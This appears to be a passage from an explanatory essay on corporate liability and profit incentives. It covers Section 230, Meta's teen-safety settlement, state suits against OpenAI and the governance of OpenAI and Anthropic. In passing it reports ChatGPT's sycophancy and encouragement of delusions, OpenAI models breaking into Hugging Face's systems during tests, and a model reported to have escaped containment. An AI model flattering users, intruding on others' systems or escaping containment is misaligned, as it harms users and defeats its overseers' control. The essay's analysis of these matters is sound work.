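Facebook had no list of local slurs in some countries. Suppose that compiling one would cost $100,000 and reduce the chance of a $10 million harm from 5% to 2%. The list would prevent an expected $300,000 of harm (3% of $10 million), so failing to compile it is careless even though a 2% chance of harm would remain. Hiring 1.25 million people to read every post would probably cost more than the harm it prevented. So a company can admit that perfect moderation is impossible and still be at fault.

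Car law is stricter about manufacturing defects. If one car in a million leaves the factory with a cracked brake line, the maker generally has to compensate anyone the defect injures, however careful the factory was. The law puts the cost on the business that sold the car rather than on the customer. The industry view that Gebru imitated leaves out this kind of liability. "We can't catch everything" is a fair reply to an accusation of carelessness, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the harm caused by defects the maker misses.

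Gebru's comparison makes the car industry look a little better than it is. Some engineers at General Motors knew for about a decade that an ignition switch could slip out of place, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The company began recalling the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually linked the fault to 124 deaths. The largest civil penalty then available for reporting a defect late was $35 million. General Motors paid far more in compensation and to resolve a criminal case, but only after it had gone years without reporting the defect or being penalised for it.

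### Drug companies and the burden of proof

In Associated Press' *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), Gebru later called for a stronger measure, a law under which technology companies "have to prove to us that they're not causing harms". She said citizens currently have to prove that a technology is harmful, and companies have moved on by the time anyone talks about regulation. Drug companies, by contrast, she said, would be "punished for not looking" for possible harms.

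An American carmaker can sell a new model without asking permission, but a drug company must first convince the Food and Drug Administration, usually with randomised trials. It doesn't have to prove that the drug is harmless. Regulators approve chemotherapy, which makes people very ill, because the benefits outweigh the harm. Read literally, Gebru's proposal is stricter than drug law, and no chatbot or social network could meet its standard.

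The more practical difficulty is that OpenAI may change ChatGPT several times in a year, while a pill stays the same for decades. A two-year trial of each version would delay useful improvements and favour rich companies over start-ups. But OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was already close to a clinical trial, and Cheng and colleagues needed only 800 people and one conversation each to measure how flattery affected people's quarrels. A regulator could require companies to measure a few harms like this in the tests they already run. These tests would miss damage that builds up over months, but requiring them would make it harder for companies to profit by not checking for harm.

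### Where the comparison strains

Unlike a carmaker, which designs its own brakes, Facebook relies on its users to write the posts. The First Amendment to the US Constitution also protects most speech, including much that is cruel or wrong, so the government can't ban a type of post as freely as it can ban a type of brake.

Harm from an app is also harder to establish than harm from a car. Investigators can take a crashed car apart and find the broken switch. If a teenager who spends five hours a day on Instagram is depressed, the app may have made her unhappy, or she may use it because she is unhappy. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had the same problem when they studied ChatGPT.

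Software should be easier to regulate than cars in one respect, because a recall is so cheap that a company can hardly refuse it on grounds of cost. General Motors had to persuade the owners of millions of cars to visit a dealer, whereas OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day.

### Section 230 and chatbots

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, has no equivalent in car law. It stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If a Facebook user libels a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Meta.

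Section 230 doesn't protect a company that helps to create the illegal material. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled against Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, because the site itself had required users to answer discriminatory questions about their sex and whether they had children. By that reasoning, a chatbot's maker should get little protection, because no other user writes the chatbot's replies. Meta's own model, for example, generated the messages telling Thongbue Wongbandue that "Big sis Billie" was a real woman. The two politicians who wrote Section 230, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it doesn't cover text produced by generative AI. A chatbot that repeats a libel word for word from someone else's website is a harder case.

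In two cases that led to rulings in May 2025, AI companies defended their chatbots without relying on Section 230, perhaps because their lawyers doubted that the argument would work. In Florida, a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The judge let claims about the app's design go ahead as product claims and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case later settled. In Georgia, a judge rejected a radio host's defamation suit against OpenAI, partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false answer hadn't believed it.

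Social media companies have relied on Section 230, with less success when the complaint is about design. Snapchat suffered an early defeat over a filter that displayed how fast the user was travelling. Three young men died in a car that had reached more than 120 miles an hour, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let their parents sue because their complaint was about something Snapchat had built, not about anybody's message.

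In August 2026 the same court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal to stop a trial over features that allegedly drove children to use its apps excessively, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026). The dismissal meant that Meta had to face a jury, but it did not establish that Section 230 never covers such features.

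### When a penalty changes behaviour

Fines and damages raise the internalised share of harm, which was α in the spending model. They change the behaviour of a profit-maximising company only if

probability of paying × amount > profit from the conduct

If a feature earns $100 million and the company has a one in five chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to deter the company. Meta's staff similarly compared expected fines with the revenue from scam ads.

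In March 2026, two juries found against Meta within two days. A New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for breaking consumer protection law. QOSHE's *Two verdicts in two days* (2026) called that amount a "rounding error" for a company worth $1.5 trillion. Meta takes in $375 million in about 16 hours. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded one plaintiff almost $6 million.

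The smaller award may be more worrying for Meta, because damages grow with the number of people harmed. If 10,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $60 billion, roughly Meta's profit for 2025. Most plaintiffs wouldn't win that much and YouTube would pay part of the damages, but a company can't dismiss the possibility as it might a single fine.

Courts can also order a company to remove the cause of a harm. New Mexico argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. States have used the same doctrine against lead paint and polluted water. Gettysburg Connection's *Two verdicts in two days* explains that the remedy for a nuisance is an order to end it. The state wanted real age checks, changes to Meta's algorithms and an independent monitor. In August the court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people, Tech Policy Press reported.

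New Mexico has since won a far larger judgment against Meta, $25 billion, in a separate privacy case. That is about an eighth of Meta's annual revenue and exceeds the combined amount that 47 other states obtained over harm to teenagers.

### The Meta settlement

The trial that Meta had tried to stop began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Four states accused the company of deliberately designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children, hiding the harm and collecting data on under-13s without their parents' consent. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that it consistently put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this was bad for them. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that he said the company would make no money from people who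 stepped away from the product.

Béjar described the incentive behind the profit argument more plainly than most internal documents do. But he testified for one side, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had only begun to defend the company's record when Meta settled on 26 August without admitting wrongdoing, so no jury decided between their accounts.

Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Some reports give a total of $18 billion, which includes a separate deal with Texas, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). New Mexico and Florida did not join, and Florida's attorney general accused the participating states of settling for "peanuts".

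Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal on the day Meta announced it, after questioning the lawyers about the details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026) gives the same date. Fortune (2026) incorrectly reported two days later that the deal still needed a judge's approval.

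#### What Meta pays

Meta will spread the payments over ten years, and about $5 billion of the total depends on what its competitors do. The table compares the payments with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion and profit of $60.5 billion.

| | Guaranteed | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Total | about $12 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Average per year | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Share of 2025 revenue | 0.6% | 0.9% |
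| Share of 2025 profit | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Paying slowly also makes the settlement cheaper. Meta (2026) puts the guaranteed part at $12.7 billion, which seems to include Texas. Ten yearly payments of $1.27 billion are worth about $9.8 billion today at 5% interest, close to the $9.89 billion that Meta charged to its accounts. Even so, operating profit fell by 37% in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Without the charge, it would have risen by about 11%.

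Sharma (2026) points out in *Two Reasons Meta's Settlement with State Attorneys General is a Win* that Meta's shares rose by as much as 4% after the settlement was announced. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 4% rise is worth $60 billion, several times the cost of the deal. Investors may have feared a much larger loss, so the rise doesn't prove that the settlement was painless. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts considered unlikely or impossible.

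Whether the conduct was profitable depends on how much Meta earned from it. In a 2023 simulation study, Amanda Raffoul and colleagues at Harvard and elsewhere estimated that Instagram made about $4 billion in 2022 from advertising to Americans aged 13 to 17. The settlement costs Meta less than half that amount per year. But Meta would have earned some of that money without the features the states objected to, and nobody outside the company knows how much.

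Another weakness of a fixed sum is that it doesn't grow if Meta's apps harm more teenagers next year or shrink if they harm fewer. The payment punishes past conduct and may deter other companies, but Meta's future incentives depend mainly on the rules it accepted and on lawsuits still to come. The settlement leaves the claims of individuals and school districts in place.

#### What Meta has to change

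The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the new rules for users under 18, and Meta's statement adds details. The time limits become stricter if competitors accept similar limits.

| Rule | At first | If competitors join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, unless a parent lifts it | 2 hours across Facebook and Instagram | 1 hour per app |
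| Night block, unless a parent lifts it | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| How long both rules last | 5 years | 10 years |

Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes, block cosmetic surgery filters and respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. It has to improve how it detects users' ages. Teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay and choose a feed that Meta's algorithms don't personalise. Direct messages are exempt from the time limits and the night block.

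The limits may do less than they appear to. Sharma cites a 2023 Gallup survey in which American teenagers spent an average of 1.2 hours a day on Instagram and Facebook together, so most of them would never reach two hours. That is a fair objection to any claim that the limits transformed teenagers' lives, but a weaker one to the two-hour limit as a safety measure, because the people most at risk may be the minority who use the apps for four or five hours. If the stricter limit of "one hour per app" means an hour on each, a teenager could still spend two hours a day on Meta's products.

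Much depends on which protections are on by default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that, according to Meta's internal data, fewer than 2% of young users had adopted some of its optional safety tools, and parents supervised fewer than 1% of young Americans' accounts. The time limit is on by default, so it should reach nearly everyone whose age Meta identifies correctly, and few parents will probably lift it. The unpersonalised feed is optional, so hardly anyone will probably use it. The personalised feed keeps people scrolling, and the settlement doesn't restrict infinite scroll. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that the business model is designed to capture young people's attention.

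Most of the settlement is a partial fix by the standards used for Google Photos and Meta's housing ads. Its time limits act directly on the harm to the heaviest users but leave the cause in place. Parents can remove the limits, which can also end after five years. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, a stronger check than Guidehouse had on housing ads. But the states seem to have to keep the audit reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Béjar said that the deal "addresses but does not solve" serious problems, and that someone independent must measure the harm young people experience rather than rely on Meta's reports.

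Meta called teenagers' safety "an absolute imperative" and said the agreement built on its "longstanding efforts". It had introduced separate accounts for teenagers in 2024. But a time limit is simple software, and Meta agreed to build this one within months. Kelly Stonelake, a whistleblower who had worked at Meta for 15 years, asked why it had taken a court case to get the company to agree.

#### Competitors

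Meta responds that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. This is a real problem for a company that is more careful than its rivals. If Instagram shuts at midnight and TikTok doesn't, Meta loses advertising money and the teenager may get no more sleep.

The settlement addresses this by giving the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors. Meta releases the last $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. Bansal and Hendrix report that the terms also cover Snap and that new laws could satisfy the requirement for equivalent rules. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors.

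A month later TikTok settled with Alabama on similar lines. It pays $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Keller considers its promises on product changes weak compared with Meta's. Uneven standards are a risk when companies negotiate one at a time, since each would like strict rules for the others and lenient ones for itself. Carmakers all face the same crash standards because the government writes them for the whole industry.

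### The states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate but largely identical lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states' main allegation is that OpenAI told the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they weren't.

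The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and helped with or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They accuse OpenAI of rushing releases without enough safety testing and of keeping up a façade of safety, including an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research. They also treat the models' sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and increase engagement. That goes further than the known facts about GPT-4o, whose flattery seems to have come from training and testing on what users liked. The states will need to show intent, or at least that OpenAI knew about the problem and carried on.

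OpenAI has denied responsibility in a similar private case, brought in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April. OpenAI answered that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If a court applied the reasoning of the pickup truck case, the misuse argument would be weak, because a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of them to be desperate teenagers. The repeated advice to seek help is a better defence, though it also raises the question of why the conversations continued.

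Suing over false claims helps the states because Section 230 can hardly apply to advertising that OpenAI wrote itself. But a company can obey a law against false claims by making fewer claims. If OpenAI responded only by deleting the word "safe" from its website, the fix would be superficial.

### A European case

Europe has more experience of ordering large platforms to change. In November 2023 Meta gave Europeans a choice between paying a monthly fee and letting it use their personal data for targeted ads. The European Commission decided in April 2025 that this broke the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, because people who refused had no equivalent free service that used less of their data. It fined Meta €200 million, about ten hours of the company's revenue.

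The fine alone was very unlikely to change Meta's mind. But the Commission could also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day Meta failed to comply. At 2025 revenue, the maximum is about $27 million a day, which would add up to the original fine every nine days. In January 2026 Meta told investors that it had agreed further changes to its "less personalized ads" with the Commission and would start introducing them that quarter.

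The case shows a regulator changing the part of Meta's business that makes money, which the American settlement did not change. It isn't evidence that Europeans are better protected from harmful content, because the Digital Markets Act concerns competition and data rather than safety. A penalty that grows daily also avoids the weakness of a fixed sum, because the company can reduce the total by complying sooner.

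### Whether liability would silence lawful speech

Masnick has long warned that making platforms liable for what users write would lead them to remove lawful posts or to stop moderating altogether. The threshold rule shows why they might remove too much. Suppose a wrongful removal and a missed harmful post each cost a company 1 cent in lost business. The company then removes posts that are more than 50% likely to be harmful. If lawsuits raise the cost of each missed harmful post to 99 cents, the threshold falls to 1%, and the company removes even a post that is 98% likely to be harmless.

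There is good evidence for this. In 2018 Congress removed some of Section 230's protection for sites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking, and Craigslist closed its entire personal ads section within days. Copyright is another example. Section 230 doesn't cover it, and platforms escape liability by removing material when someone complains. In 2016 Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample drawn from 108 million of these complaints and found nearly 30% were of questionable validity.

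Masnick's other fear also has a basis in history. In 1991 a court found that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a libel because it hadn't reviewed the material. In 1995 another court held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable, partly because it did moderate its message boards. The two rulings gave companies a reason not to review what users posted, and Congress passed Section 230 largely to reverse that incentive.

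These examples all concern liability for content. A duty to design a safe product works differently. Meta can't satisfy a night block by deleting lawful posts, because it must switch off the app at midnight whatever the teenager is reading. The Snapchat ruling likewise gave the company no reason to censor anyone.

The boundary between regulating design and regulating content isn't always clear. A California law would have made companies assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful material, which sounds like a rule about design. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit kept that requirement on hold, because companies could comply only by judging lawful content on the state's behalf. The Meta settlement raises some of the same problems. A moderator with six hours to respond to a report may find it easier to delete the post than to assess it. Age checks may also require adults to identify themselves,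 which threatens anonymous speech, as Lawfare argues.

Keller adds that the First Amendment would bar states from passing many of these rules as laws, and that settlements appear to offer a way around it. Users, including the children concerned, had no say in the negotiations. Prospect calls this way of making policy arguably undemocratic, but accepts that the changes look sensible and that a court can quickly punish Meta for breaking them. These are strong reasons to prefer legislation, and to have it regulate features such as notifications and time limits rather than what people may read.

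### Protecting employees who report harm

Courts and regulators rely on people who know what happens inside a company. Gebru called whistleblower protection part of the "baseline" for making AI fairer. The law has given whistleblowers more protection since 2021, though not much more.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the largest AI models from punishing employees who report a serious danger to the public, and the biggest of those companies must set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

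Most of the harms Gebru worries about don't happen in a single incident. An engineer who found that a chatbot was feeding users' delusions, one user at a time, or marking down job applicants for their dialect would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but a harmful product may be legal. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers across the United States and cover a wider range of dangers. In the European Union, general whistleblower protections have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

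None of the American protections would clearly have helped Gebru. Her paper on language models didn't accuse Google of breaking the law or predict a catastrophe.

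## Whether companies with other goals do better

If a profit goal makes fixes superficial, organisations that put something else first should make deeper ones. Two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have a legal duty to consider more than their owners' returns, and Wikipedia has no owners to pay. A company can easily say that money comes second, so the useful evidence is what these organisations did when safety required them to give something up. This evidence can still mislead, because a decision that loses money this year may earn more later.

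### What a public benefit charter requires

Directors of an ordinary American company generally have to serve its stockholders. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis cites Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. His offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have broken their duty, even if they had thought he would run a public forum badly.

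A public benefit corporation gives its directors more freedom to put safety ahead of profit but rarely forces them to. Under Delaware law, they must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't set a weight for each. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, so a user harmed by a chatbot can't sue on this ground. In a listed company, the stockholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts will also accept almost any decision by directors who were well informed and had no personal stake in it.

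A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change more than a year later, so hardly anyone outside the company noticed when it withdrew its promise.

The flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues offers a rough check on whether a company's legal form affects its products. Anthropic's model favoured the sponsored airline less often than Google's did, and Google's less often than OpenAI's. Google is an ordinary company and the other two are public benefit corporations, so legal form doesn't predict the order. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, and OpenAI had become a public benefit corporation only weeks before it released the model tested.

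### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company to raise money, but capped investors' returns and kept the non-profit's board in control.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its biggest investor, and within five days Altman was back with a mostly new board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not run the company without its staff. Many employees had a financial motive, because they were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company's success, although loyalty to Altman may have mattered as much. The board never tied the dismissal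 to a particular safety decision, so the episode is better evidence about who held power than about product safety.

According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the crisis started OpenAI's effort to restructure. Delaware News (2025) reports that the company first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and OpenAI accepted a smaller change. The table summarises a comparison by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring.

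| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the non-profit control the company? | Yes, including its management | No | Only in safety and security decisions, and in choosing directors |

The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Its other powers matter more than this stake. Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, according to the commitments listed in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. This is much stricter than the usual duty to balance the two. If a safeguard served the mission and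 cost $1 billion, a director would have to disregard the loss to investors. A safety committee of the foundation's board can also stop the company from releasing a model.

OpenAI claims in *Built to benefit everyone* to have the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. In The Philadelphia Inquirer, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit foundation's control of the business "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the foundation had ever imposed its values on it.

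There is now a little evidence against Weissman's view. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. But OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee made these requests, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays led to real fixes or just more paperwork.

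The foundation also seems badly equipped to oversee a large company. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation had hired people to give away money, but the coalition could find nobody hired to help the part-time directors with oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the non-profit as a "grantmaking organization".

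Even if the foundation is conscientious, it has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. It holds a stake worth nearly $200 billion and wants to spend money on curing diseases. A higher share price would pay for more research, so its directors could come to see profit as serving the mission. The ban on considering stockholders' interests doesn't clearly rule out that reasoning.

Unlike an ordinary public benefit charter, the agreement is backed by public officials, because OpenAI made its commitments to the two attorneys general. The attorneys general could also agree to relax it. In June 2026, Fortune quoted a prediction that OpenAI might ask them to if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

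### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued OpenAI and Altman for $150 billion. He accused them of abandoning the founding mission for commercial interests, especially the partnership with Microsoft. OpenAI answered that a pure non-profit could not have raised enough money to build advanced AI, and that Musk had once supported a commercial structure.

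A jury in Oakland rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 after deliberating for less than two hours. It found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether the restructuring was justified. The trial's most useful evidence about OpenAI's goals is the testimony, including Kolter's account of the delays.

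### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and made it a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors have to balance that purpose against stockholders' returns, even when they make decisions about safety. OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission when they make such decisions.

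Anthropic's main addition is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of the company's directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and that they come from fields such as AI safety and national security.

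Critics have long doubted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could resist the company's owners. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fortune later reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate it.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which changed who holds power. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects a majority of the board, while a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

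This protects Anthropic from outside investors who want more profit, but it also makes the public depend on seven people's intentions. Those founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so they may care less about money than most owners do. The trust is a weak safeguard if they change their minds. It has appointed directors, but there is no well-known case of it blocking a management decision.

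Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic faced several such tests in 2026.

### What Anthropic gave up

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic then refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the government stopped doing business with Anthropic and labelled it a supply-chain risk, which also discouraged defence contractors from using Claude. The Next Web reported that a federal appeals court upheld the label in September by two votes to one.

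The contract was small for Anthropic, whose revenue exceeded $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but the label put much more business at risk. Publicity from the dispute did help make Claude the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store. But Anthropic's managers could hardly have counted on that when they refused, and OpenAI quickly signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. A company that cared only about money would probably have looked for a compromise, so the refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic's other goals affect what it does. The evidence is narrow, though, because Anthropic refused two uses and was willing to sell to the military for many others.

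Anthropic backed down from a different commitment in the same month. In its 2023 safety policy, it had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that unconditional promise from the version it published in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told TIME that it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

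Kaplan's reasoning is what one would expect from the argument about competition, and it applies to well-intentioned companies as much as to greedy ones. If Anthropic stopped and its competitors didn't, less careful developers might produce the same dangerous models. But a company can use the same reasoning to excuse almost any weakening of a promise, and the reasoning also suits investors. A promise that lapses when it becomes expensive also fails one of the tests for a lasting fix.

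Anthropic's share filing supports the same conclusion. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic plays down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety and warns that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. But companies write such filings partly to avoid being sued by investors, so this one may understate what Anthropic's managers would give up for safety.

#### The six-week delay

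Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but a month later it did. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building stronger models to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

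Outside forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought the delay would have little effect on when AI becomes dangerous (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

| Measure | Median effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
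| The same wait, but 60–90 days long | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. The forecasts assume that companies keep up the waits throughout very rapid progress. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay.

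Anthropic continued its research during the six-week delay, which helps to explain why the delay is forecast to have gained the world only a few days. But the forecast measures only time gained, and the delay could still have produced a deep fix for one model if Anthropic used it to repair something it would otherwise have left broken. Outsiders will need to see what changed before they can judge that.

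Profit could explain much of the delay. Claude is Anthropic's most valuable property, so even an owner who cared only about profit would pay to stop thieves from copying it. Reliable models are also easier to sell. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not think Anthropic had wasted their money. The company could also afford to wait, since it had about $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count.

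In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends a version of the business case for safety. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and customers and other companies copy them. He asks recruits who join because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. If this works, a profit goal could spread real safety measures as well as superficial ones. It should work best for practices that recruits can see and understand, and recruits know far more about AI than the general public does. Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. The military dispute supports this claim, but outsiders can't check most of the other cases.

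In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in September that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees but objects to leaving the matter to Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. This objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because nobody outside Anthropic can hold him to a voluntary delay.

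### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI also paused some of its training, though the pause was more limited than headlines suggested. Heath (2026) reported it for TIME in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August, the day OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

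One reason for the pause was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, the incident Gebru blamed on careless testing. The other was that an upcoming model called Astra seemed likely to reach OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability.

OpenAI did accept some costs. 刘 (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*) that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. Investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth, and its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in one quarter. Some commenters suspected that the two-week training pause was marketing, or that a laboratory could use safety to explain a training run that had gone badly. An outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right.

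The order of events fits the argument about visible harm well. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of their tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". A server crashed on 4 July, and the tests resumed three days later. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI realised that its models were behind the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it and gone to the police. The long pause came after the break-in was public. This is partly because OpenAI could not respond to an attack it hadn't noticed. But OpenAI had not been running its monitoring software on those tests, and its directors were supposed to ignore profit in this kind of decision. It is not public whether the foundation's safety committee knew about the earlier warnings.

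OpenAI paused after a break-in and a police report, but a profit-maximising company would have done the same. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's goals than Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon is of Anthropic's. OpenAI paused training again in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

### Evidence from care homes

A few decisions by two AI companies can't show what a profit goal does on average. Care homes allow a better comparison, because thousands of for-profit and non-profit homes do the same work. In 2009 Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies comparing the two types. In 40 studies, every statistically significant difference favoured non-profit homes, and in three, every one favoured for-profit homes. The rest had mixed results or found no clear difference. Non-profit homes scored about 11% higher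 on staffing, and their residents had 9% lower odds of pressure sores.

The homes may have differed in other ways, such as how ill their residents were. But if these figures are roughly right, removing the profit goal moderately reduces a harm that families find hard to see, as we would expect if profit goals make fixes superficial. Many non-profit homes are still worse than many for-profit ones.

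### Wikipedia

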